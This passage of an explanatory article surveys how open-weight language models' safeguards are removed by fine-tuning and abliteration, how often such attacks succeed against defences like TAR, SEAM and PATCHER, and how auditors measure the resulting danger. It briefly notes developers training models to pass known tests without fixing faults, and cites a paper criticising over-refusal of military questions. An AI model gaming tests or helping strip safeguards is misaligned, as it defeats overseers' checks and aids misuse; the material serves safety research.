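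Milder tampering may better predict the success of prompt attacks. The success of disturbing activations, removing weights or fine-tuning on harmless text tended to correlate with it. When the team used four attack results to predict the worst prompt attack, the predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcomes using prompt attacks alone, and 0.83 when tampering attacks could be included. The gain is modest, and the 65 model versions are far from independent, since they share one original model and nearly all come from eight training runs.

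The researchers repeated the comparison on nine versions of the same model that other groups had fine-tuned, eight to refuse harmful requests more reliably and one to comply with them. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to work better than prompt attacks, and every safety method failed against some form of tampering. But with only nine models, the researchers found no clear evidence that success at tampering predicted success with the five prompt attacks. The evidence that tampering results predict prompt-attack results is therefore weaker for refusals, which shadow alignment and the weak-to-strong jailbreak target, than for unlearned knowledge.

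### What an auditor needs to see

The same disagreement arises over audits, in which outsiders check a company's system for risks. In a 2021 comment on a draft of the European Union's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave checks on inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit, even when the public will never have more than that.

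Casper and colleagues argue, in part, that prompts can reveal a failure but can't show that none exists. An auditor who can examine the model's activations has at least some chance of finding evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With prompts alone, an auditor can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users. Also showing that the model's internal states carry no information about which kind of user it is talking to would give much stronger evidence that it treats them alike. The researchers say that methods for establishing this are still imperfect.

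An auditor with only black-box access may also be unable to tell whether a hosted service declined a request because the model refused or because a filter blocked the answer. The distinction makes no difference to current customers, but it matters a great deal if the company later publishes the weights or loses control of them. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

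Giving auditors more access creates a risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest reducing this risk through restricted interfaces, on-site work and legal duties like those of financial auditors. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. They also want auditors to see documentation, training data and internal test results, which even the weights don't provide.

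*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should include black-box tests, because they measure how the actual system behaves. They also work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. If customers can only send text, a 99% success rate for fine-tuning describes an attack that none of them can carry out. A prompt test of the complete service, with its filters on, comes much closer to what they can do. The same paper treats black-box access as a minimum and leaves open when auditors need more, so it conflicts less with Casper and colleagues' paper than the two titles suggest.

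For a served model, the disagreement is about whether weaknesses found by tampering predict prompts that attackers will later discover. Che and colleagues' results provide some evidence that they do for unlearned knowledge, but little so far for refusals. Until there is better evidence, a prompt test is the more direct measure of a service that offers no fine-tuning and keeps its weights secure. If the developer offers fine-tuning, the altered copies need their own tests. If the weights leak, attackers no longer have to use the system that the prompt test measured.

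## How dangerous is a model once its safeguards are gone?

An attack success rate measures only how often a model answers harmful requests after someone has removed its refusals. Whether those answers are correct and useful depends on the model's ability. Even correct, useful answers lead to harm only if someone who wants to do damage acts on them and succeeds where they would otherwise have failed.

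### Multiplying compliance by accuracy

A simple way to combine willingness and ability is to multiply them:

$$D = c \times a$$

Here $c$ is the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with, and $a$ is the share of questions on the same subject that it answers correctly. Suppose a large model complies with 2% of dangerous requests and answers 80% of the questions correctly, so it scores 0.016. A small model that also complies with 2% but answers only 40% correctly scores 0.008, so the two look almost equally harmless. If an attack raises compliance to 95% in both models, the large one scores 0.76 and the small one 0.38.

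Multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy only approximates the share of dangerous requests it answers correctly. If a model complies with half of the requests and can answer half correctly, the product is 25%, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how much the two halves overlap. The possible error shrinks as compliance approaches 100%. With 98% compliance and 74% accuracy on the same questions, the true share is between 72% and 74%.

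Guessing also inflates the score if the questions are multiple-choice. With four options per question, a model that answers every question at random scores 0.25, which is higher than the 0.17 scored by a model that is 85% accurate but complies with only one request in five.

### The safety gap in Llama 3

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) used this product in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is how much this capability rises when someone removes a model's safeguards. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights.

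They measured compliance with 283 questions about biological weapons, written by a language model, and used an automatic judge to decide whether each answer complied. They measured accuracy with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of related knowledge whose questions are mostly harmless in themselves. They recorded whichever of the four answer letters had the highest probability, so refusing couldn't lower a model's score.

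They then removed the safeguards by fine-tuning each model on 51 harmful examples and, separately, by abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of the weights. Each score below is their compliance figure for biology multiplied by their accuracy figure for biology.

| Model size | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | Compliance, abliterated | Score, original | Score, fine-tuned | Score, abliterated |
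|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 67% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | not tested | 0.03 | 0.68 | not tested |

Neither attack changed any model's accuracy by more than one percentage point, so the models already had the knowledge before their safeguards were removed. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. Scores after removal rise with every increase in size, but the gap does not always. With abliteration, it is 0.73 for the 8-billion-weight model and 0.66 for the 70-billion-weight one, because the larger model already complied with 18% of the requests before removal. An earlier 70-billion-weight version, which the team left out of its graphs, complied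 with 39%, and its gap is only 0.50. A narrow gap can therefore mean that the original safeguards were poor. The score after removal is more useful than the gap for estimating how dangerous a stripped model is.

Some of the growth also comes from the attack working better on larger models. Between the 1-billion and 8-billion-weight models, accuracy after abliteration rose from 56% to 74%, while compliance rose proportionally more, from 67% to 98%. In the study's other family, Qwen 2.5, the gap between the original and abliterated models' scores widened mostly because larger models refused more reliably before the attack. From 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, the original models' score fell from 0.50 to 0.18, while the score after abliteration rose from 0.60 to 0.82.

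The team also fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, some of them explicit refusals. Surprisingly, its compliance with questions about biological weapons rose from 0% to 86%, more than the 73% it reached after the harmful fine-tuning.

The score doesn't measure how well a model writes once its safeguards are removed. When another language model graded answers to harmless trivia questions, harmful fine-tuning lowered quality from 93% to 70% for the 8-billion-weight model but only from 97% to 92% for the 405-billion-weight model. Abliteration changed quality by no more than two points for any Llama model. The score therefore overrates the small fine-tuned models more than the others.

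Picking the right answer from four options is also very different from guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Nobody checked whether the compliant answers were correct, and a public set of dangerous questions with expert answers would itself be a hazard. The researchers acknowledge that the scores are too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. The scores could also be too low, because a multiple-choice test doesn't let a model search the web or correct a user's mistakes.

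### What OpenAI got out of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* comes closer to measuring ability. OpenAI's researchers treated removing refusals as a first step. Someone who stops there gets whatever the model can already do, while a well-funded group could also train it in biology or hacking. The researchers therefore imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

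For biology, OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b further reinforcement learning on specialist questions and trained it to use a web browser. The released model had scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. Most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and the model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

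OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average.

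It was generally stronger in biology than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but often only by a little. For example, it was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of practical know-how, and within the margin of error of all three on the long-form questions. In SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Cybersecurity training improved the model much less. Removing refusals made no difference, because the released gpt-oss had never refused in these tests. The researchers trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, neither model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, and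 had little to do with hacking knowledge. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product, and its researchers list reasons they may have underestimated the model's maximum ability, including small training sets and simple tools. However, they didn't give the rival open-weight models the same training, so their comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers could already get. They also warn that a series of releases could reach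 a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

That warning has become more relevant since August 2025, because o3 is no longer a leading model. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, open-weight models are now less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones in capability. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed Kimi K3 shortly before its developer published the weights. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. But both organizations tested the hosted version, so the result can't show what further training would add.

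### A benchmark for terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) reports pilot results from the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The non-profit collected almost 2,500 responses from 27 models to prompts based on how terrorists might use AI. About a third gave usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search.

The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. A judge that checks only for stock refusal phrases would have counted those answers as safe.

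The pilot included two abliterated models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, these two produced only about 7% of the responses, so most of the useful help must have come from models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, while the two abliterated models and two Mistral models ranked least safe. Whether a developer publishes a model's weights evidently doesn't determine how the model behaves before anyone tampers with it.

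Presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Removing safeguards therefore makes the most difference to people who state a harmful purpose openly, because those willing to lie can already get some help from a model that still has its safeguards. If that model is hosted, though, the provider may notice.

Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up, and together they covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified. The organisation describes the results as a conservative floor. That is reasonable for how readily the models comply, because a persistent user would probably get more out of them. It is less clear that the results are a floor for harm, because the pilot graded text and did not test what people could do with it. The finding about stripped models also rests on only two models, with roughly 90 responses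 from each.

The organisation has a stake in the subject. It funded its own pilot, wants developers to treat terrorism as a separate safety category, and offers to help them build its classification into their tests. Its director, Adam Hadley, would rather intervene in how people distribute and evaluate open models, and does not call for a ban on them. The developers' own testing is hard to compare with the pilot. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mention extremism in the safety documents for recent models but do not define it there.

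### How far stripped models have spread

According to Michigan Public, one large hosting site listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Removing safeguards also takes less skill than it used to. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes tests in which Financial Times journalists used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. Google told the Financial Times that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment.

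The tool's developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release the previous year, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Even if the count is right, 13 million downloads don't show how many people use these models. One person may download dozens of versions, and automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, but one downloaded copy can also serve many people. The method also may not have worked on every model labeled "abliterated". Dombrowski and colleagues could not find a usable refusal direction in the smallest Qwen model, and failed to make a good abliterated version of the largest Llama.

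People also want these models for many reasons. Some users have said on social media that they generate pornography with them. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) argues that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and that models hinder this when they refuse legitimate questions about violence. The paper tests how often 31 public models refuse such questions and tries abliteration on a military model.

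*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. However, removing safeguards is starting to require less skill. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests the safety of AI models for developers, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do what once took a senior employee at a leading laboratory.

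### Misuse on record

There is little public evidence that people have used models with their safeguards removed to cause serious harm. Michigan Public reports that a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. It also reports that someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get around a model's refusals, and another user recommended the safeguard-removal tool that the Financial Times later tested. These examples show interest, and perhaps use, but neither is a documented case of a completed attack or fraud.

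Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical assistance with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links them to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools. The count covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many cases involved models whose safeguards had been removed. A link between a tool and an attack also doesn't establish that the attack would have failed without the tool.

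Some of the best-known cases of misuse involve ordinary commercial chatbots. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes an attack whose perpetrator allegedly planned it with ChatGPT. The model had safeguards, and OpenAI could see the conversations. Its safety team recommended contacting the local police about the potential threat, but the company did not.

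The imbalance may exist partly because hosted services keep records. A stripped model can run on a private computer without an internet connection, so no provider sees the questions, and investigators may learn about them only if they seize the machine. If investigators discovered 80% of cases involving hosted chatbots and 10% of those involving local models, then with 30 cases of each kind, the public record would show 24 and 3. The lack of documented attacks with stripped models is therefore weak evidence that none have happened, though it gives no reason to assume that many have.

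### Could they have looked it up anyway?

The tool's developer described AI to NPR as a system for processing and retrieving information, akin to a search engine. If he is right, a stripped model may comply with every request and still add very little. What matters is uplift, the difference that the model makes to a person's chance of success:

$$U = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

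Suppose a harmful project has three stages. Without a model, someone has a 50% chance of getting the plan right, a 10% chance of then obtaining the materials, and a 20% chance of then carrying it out. The chance of completing all three is 1%. A model that makes the planning flawless but helps with nothing else raises that chance to 2%. This is a small effect for any one person, who still fails 98% of the time, but among thousands of people who try, the model would double the number who succeed.

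Some analysts doubt that AI will have a dramatic effect on terrorism. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and repeats the criticism that claims in this area are often based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, argue that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. Terrorists have also tended to prefer cheap, simple and reliable technology. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes materials and practical skill that no text can supply.

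A model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is cheap, simple and hard to monitor, so the historical preference for basic technology doesn't rule out its use. Broekaret and Clarke themselves point out that small gains in efficiency can add up over time.

A model can also do things that a search engine can't, such as fit its advice to a user's situation or work out why something failed. OpenAI's gpt-oss study offers some evidence of this. In one of its tests, each question described the result of an experiment in which someone had performed a step wrongly, and the model had to identify the mistake. The test used laboratory protocols that experts had followed themselves and that do not appear online, so a model could not simply retrieve the answers. Both the released and the specially trained gpt-oss did significantly better on this test than the other open-weight models.

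The terrorism pilot tested the objection more directly. It graded what the models added to the information a competent person could have found in a similar time, using web searches equivalent to the prompts. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. One such answer per model is a low threshold, and the comparison depends on the quality of the searches. Still, the result suggests that the objection fails for some requests, even if it holds for many others.

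Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, worries more about the encouragement these models give than the information they provide. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to violent plans, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. That person might learn only what a web search would have shown them, so comparing the models' answers with search results would miss this effect.

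## Can training make safeguards survive tampering?

Ordinary safety training prepares a model for harmful requests but not for changes to its weights. Since 2023, researchers have tried to prepare models for such changes too. Some methods simulate an attack during training. Others try to make the model break down if someone trains it for harmful purposes, or to remove information from the model that such training could use. Developers have to apply any of these methods before they release the model.

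### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known method, TAR (short for "tampering attack resistance"). It starts from a model that already has a conventional safeguard, such as refusals. The developer repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack achieves less. With $\theta$ for the weights, the objective is

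$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[ L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term averages the harm that remains after a range of simulated attacks. The second grows if the model gets worse at ordinary text, or if its internal states for that text drift from their earlier values. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. Without the second term, a developer could resist tampering by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless.

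Suppose two versions of a model each refuse 99% of harmful requests, but after the same simulated attack, one still refuses 60% and the other 10%. Ordinary safety training would rate the two versions equally because it evaluates the model only before the attack. TAR's objective favours the version that still refuses 60%.

TAR approximates how the original weights affect the harm after an attack. It computes which adjustment would make the attacked copy safer and applies that adjustment to the original. An exact calculation would require tracing each original weight's influence through every update in the attack.

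The measure of harm also matters a great deal. An obvious choice is to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss shot up for the attack's first few updates and then fell again, so the defence would have stopped only an impatient attacker. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded high entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

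If a model gives four possible next words 25% each, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Training for high entropy after an attack pushes the attacked copy towards guessing, and the defence eventually held for the whole simulated attack when the team used this measure. For refusals, the team used a loss that falls as the attacked copy's preference for a refusal over a harmful answer grows.

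The team tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, including some it had added because they broke earlier versions. It reported that TAR resisted hundreds of fine-tuning updates and did much better than 12 other safeguards at similar levels of general ability. The tampering tests covered only fine-tuning by an attacker with far less compute than pretraining requires.

### Making harmful training backfire

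SEAM, which Wang and others introduced in 2025, lets the attacker train the model but tries to make the training ruin it. Kuo and colleagues describe its central term as the cosine similarity between two gradients, one for harmful answers and one for ordinary answers:

$$L_{\text{SD}} = \cos\left(\nabla L_{\text{harm}},\, \nabla L_{\text{ord}}\right)$$

Training pushes this towards −1, where the gradients point in opposite directions. The reason appears when we work out what one small harmful update, of step size $\eta$, does to the loss on ordinary text:

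$$\Delta L_{\text{ord}} \approx -\eta \; \nabla L_{\text{harm}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{ord}}$$

In a model with only two weights, a harmful gradient of (3, 4) and an ordinary gradient of (−4, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.96. With a step size of 0.01, one update lowers the harmful loss by 0.25, as the attacker wants, but raises the ordinary loss by 0.24. If the ordinary gradient were (4, 3), the same update would lower the ordinary loss by 0.24, so the attack would also make the model more capable.

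SEAM also directly trains the model away from harmful answers and towards refusals. The two gradients are opposed at the released weights and those near them, but both change as an attack moves the weights further, and the formula doesn't guarantee that they stay opposed. An attack that doesn't follow the harmful gradient avoids the trap altogether.

Fine-tuning can quickly bring back harmful answers because the model's internal states for harmful text still carry useful information. Representation noising, which Rosati and others proposed in 2024, trains those states to resemble Gaussian noise, so that an attacker has less of that information to use. If this worked completely, harmful training would have to teach the model the subject again. However, Tamirisa and colleagues found in their own comparison that the method did not withstand their attacks. In a later fine-tuning test by Kuo and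 colleagues, attacks succeeded 75.8% of the time against a model with this defence and 76.6% against one without it.

A newer group of methods is designed to slow harmful training by making the loss curve much more steeply in some directions than in others. If the loss is 10,000 times as steeply curved along one weight as along another, plain gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steep direction, so it needs thousands of them to make much progress along the shallow one. An attack therefore takes longer if the changes it needs lie in shallow directions. The delay depends on the attacker's training method, though, because some handle uneven curvature much better than others. Rosati and others proposed a defence of this type in 2025 and published a paper on the limits of the approach in 2026.

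### How the claims held up

In December 2024, four months after TAR appeared, Qi, Wei and others examined several of these defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They welcomed efforts to make attacks harder but warned against relying too heavily on the existing methods. Kuo and colleagues cite this paper and a 2025 MIT thesis as evidence that simple variations on a fine-tuning attack can break defences built to resist fine-tuning.

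Casper and colleagues found a similar gap across the field. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when others attack these defences, the best last only several hundred updates. Models whose defences last longer tend to lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency.

The gap is hard to measure because one figure is in examples and the other is in updates. An update usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples per batch, 10,000 examples amount to about 313 updates, which matches what outside testers find. With four per batch, they amount to 2,500 updates, and the claim would be several times too high. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in updates, which makes the discrepancy look larger than Casper and colleagues' wording supports.

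Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, TamperBench, avoids the problem by running the same search over attack settings against every model. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, including two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. A defence that only works against certain settings is unlikely to survive this search. Every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74 out of 1.

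Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, whose weights the defences' own developers had published. Only two of the five showed any improvement over the ordinary model:

- A method called CRL, which trains harmful and harmless internal states apart, reduced the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Against malicious attacks, the average stayed at 0.85.
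- TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the ability test before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the ordinary one.

Eight percentage points of TAR's loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The harm score also depends partly on how specific and convincing an answer is, so a less capable model can score lower without refusing more often. Some of TAR's apparent resistance to tampering may therefore come from lost ability.

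The team also tested seven defences on three models with about 8 billion weights each. With four of the defences, including one that makes a model degrade under harmful training, the average harm score after attack was within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' ability scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and attacks still raised the average harm score to at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The team used each defence's default settings, which may not suit every model.

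Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defences against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 updates and 2% harmful data. Booster then kept Qwen3-8B's harm score at 0.07, compared with 0.56 without a defence. A tuned version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

This is still useful in cases that resemble the weak attack more than the strong one, such as a company fine-tuning a model on customer records that contain a few harmful passages, or a customer hiding harmful examples among ordinary ones on a hosted service. But someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals has no reason to limit harmful examples to 2%.

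In a smaller test, a larger model was no more resistant to tampering. After 30 trials of one harmful fine-tuning attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83. Part of this difference could come from the larger model writing better answers, since both had largely stopped refusing by then.

### Removing refusals without training

The tests so far mostly used fine-tuning, which these defences simulate during training or try to disrupt. Kuo and colleagues tested an attack that doesn't train the model. They trained SEAM and TAR into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of the weights. The table shows the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests before and after the edit.

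| Test set | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the model refuse more before abliteration but barely protected it afterwards. We would expect this, because SEAM is designed to damage the model when an attacker follows the fine-tuning gradient, and abliteration doesn't follow that gradient.

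The "after" figures again count the best of 96 edits for each request. This overstates how well a single edit works, since one chosen at random succeeded against SEAM only 4% to 5% of the time. But an attacker can test the edits on some sample requests and keep the best ones, instead of repeating the full search for every request. Ten edits chosen this way reached 70%, 96% and 93%, almost as high as with all 96.

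TAR's results are less certain than the main table suggests. That table reports that the full search succeeded against TAR on 62% of AdvBench requests and 33% of HarmBench requests, but Kuo and colleagues' separate table on smaller searches puts the same rates at 68% and 77%. The 33% figure is hard to believe because twenty random edits already succeeded on 66% of HarmBench requests, and a search that includes more edits can't succeed on fewer. In another comparison, with a different judge and setup, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time on BeaverTails, compared with 26% in the main table. TAR did better than SEAM each time, but how much better is unclear.

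TAR also lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge to 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model and 63.0% for the SEAM one. Kuo and colleagues trained both defences themselves, and simulated shorter attacks for TAR than its official recipe for refusals does, so the original developers might have achieved a better balance between protection and knowledge.

Their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning, applies TAR's idea to abliteration. During training, it finds the edit that makes harmful answers most likely, applies it to a copy of the model, and adjusts the original weights to make harmful answers less likely in the edited copy. On a Gemma model with one billion weights, this reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% with no other defence, from 80% to 64% on top of SEAM, and from 76% to 55% on top of TAR. With no other defence, the model also began refusing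 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

On the larger Llama model, the new defence lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded 77% of the time. Combined with TAR, it lowered the rates to 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. Training against one kind of tampering evidently doesn't protect against another by itself, and even against the best combination, an attacker still had a good chance of getting an answer.

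*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) also argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or internal states with far fewer resources. Casper and colleagues list several further changes, including merging and compressing models, that nobody has yet tested thoroughly against these defences.

### Longer rehearsals

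One possible reason for the defences' failures is that they rehearse attacks that are too short. Simulating long ones is expensive if the developer has to run a new attack for every small adjustment to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a June paper by a team mostly from Tsinghua University, presents a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs one long simulated attack, records the total change in the weights as an "attack vector" $\delta$, and reuses that vector for hundreds of adjustments. In each of them, it trains the model to give safe answers with and without the attack vector:

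$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha) \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the attacked version. At $\alpha = 1$, training could become unstable and leave the model incoherent, so the team used $\alpha = 0.5$.

The paper includes a mathematical argument for long rehearsals. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error in the defender's gradient, compared with the gradient it would calculate if it could simulate the real attack exactly. For small step sizes $\eta$, and leaving out smaller terms,

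$$\sigma \le \eta\, a\, n + \eta\, b\, g\, (n - m)$$

where $n$ is the number of updates in the real attack and $m$ the number in the rehearsal. The constants $a$ and $b$ limit how quickly the attacker's and defender's gradients can change, and $g$ limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. The closer the rehearsal comes to the length of the real attack, the smaller the second term. Reusing an attack vector adds only a term in $\eta^2$, which is why the shortcut costs little accuracy.

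In the experiments, lengthening the rehearsal from 50 to 300 updates greatly improved the defence, and further increases helped less. The standard test attack had 2,000 updates, so the difference between attack and rehearsal length in the formula shrank by only 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700. The bound correctly implies that longer rehearsal helps, but by itself it can't explain so large an improvement. It also assumes that the rehearsal uses the attacker's data, which a developer can't know in advance.

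On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the attack succeeded 39% to 59% of the time after ordinary safety training, depending on the test set, and 18% to 27% of the time after PATCHER. On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, it succeeded 48% to 91% of the time after ordinary safety training and 26% to 56% after PATCHER. PATCHER also made the Qwen model more resistant to prompt attacks it had never trained against. For example, adding computed strings to the prompt worked 15.0% of the time, down from 53.5%. When the harmful fine-tuning data came from a less familiar source, the benefit could almost disappear. On one test set, the attack succeeded 71% of the time with PATCHER and 76% with ordinary safety training.

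The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the judge. Averaged over the three test sets, the main judge put the Qwen model's rates at 51% without PATCHER and 21% with it. Four other language models judged the same comparison and found a gap of only three to six percentage points, though all four ranked PATCHER first. A student labelled 650 answers by hand and found almost as many harmful ones in total as the main judge had, which supports that judge's ratings. But the team gave no separate figures for each defence, so the labels don't show which judge measured the difference between defences correctly.

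The team also tested attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. Changing one ordinary training setting raised the attacks' average success rate to 44.9%, and other changes raised it above 60%, although PATCHER still did better than the alternatives in that test. The researchers acknowledge the weakness and suggest rehearsing a wider variety of attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest the same for the field as a whole, but add that training after pretraining may never remove some knowledge deeply enough.

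A model that resists change can also be harder to train for legitimate purposes. After training on grade-school mathematics alongside the harmful material, the PATCHER model answered 29.6% of test questions correctly with full fine-tuning, but 16.6% or 20.0% with low-rank adaptation, the cheaper method that most hobbyists and small companies can afford. People release weights largely so that others can adapt them, and a defence that blocked adaptation in general would remove much of that benefit.

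### Resistance as a cost

According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If so, "resistant" can only mean expensive to defeat. We can write a model's resistance as the price of the cheapest attack that works:

$$R = \min_{c \in C} \, \text{cost}(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(c(M)) \ge h, \;\; U(c(M)) \ge u$$

As before, $C$ is the set of changes an attacker can make to the model $M$. $H$ and $U$ measure the changed model's harmfulness and ability, and $h$ and $u$ are the levels the attacker needs. Because the formula takes a minimum, resistance depends only on the cheapest attack that reaches both levels. If a developer raises the cost of fine-tuning to $10,000 but leaves abliteration at $5, the resistance is $5.

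The cost of an attack includes failed attempts. *Badllama 3* put the cost of removing the safeguards from an 8-billion-weight model at less than 50 cents in 2024, so the 40 trials that TamperBench allows for each attack would cost about $20. If an attempt ruins a copy of a self-destructing model, the attacker loses that training run but can start again from the original download.

Tamirisa and colleagues set an upper limit on how much tampering a safeguard needs to resist. Someone with a large fraction of the computing power used for pretraining could train their own model without safeguards, so there is little point in defending against them. Current defences are very far below this limit. Suppose a safeguard survives 10,000 updates, each on eight examples of 500 tokens, for a total of 40 million tokens. If the developer pretrained the model on 10 trillion tokens, it used 250,000 times as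 many, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computing in pretraining as in tampering. The safeguard would have to survive 2,500 times as many updates before removing it took even 1% of the computing used for pretraining.

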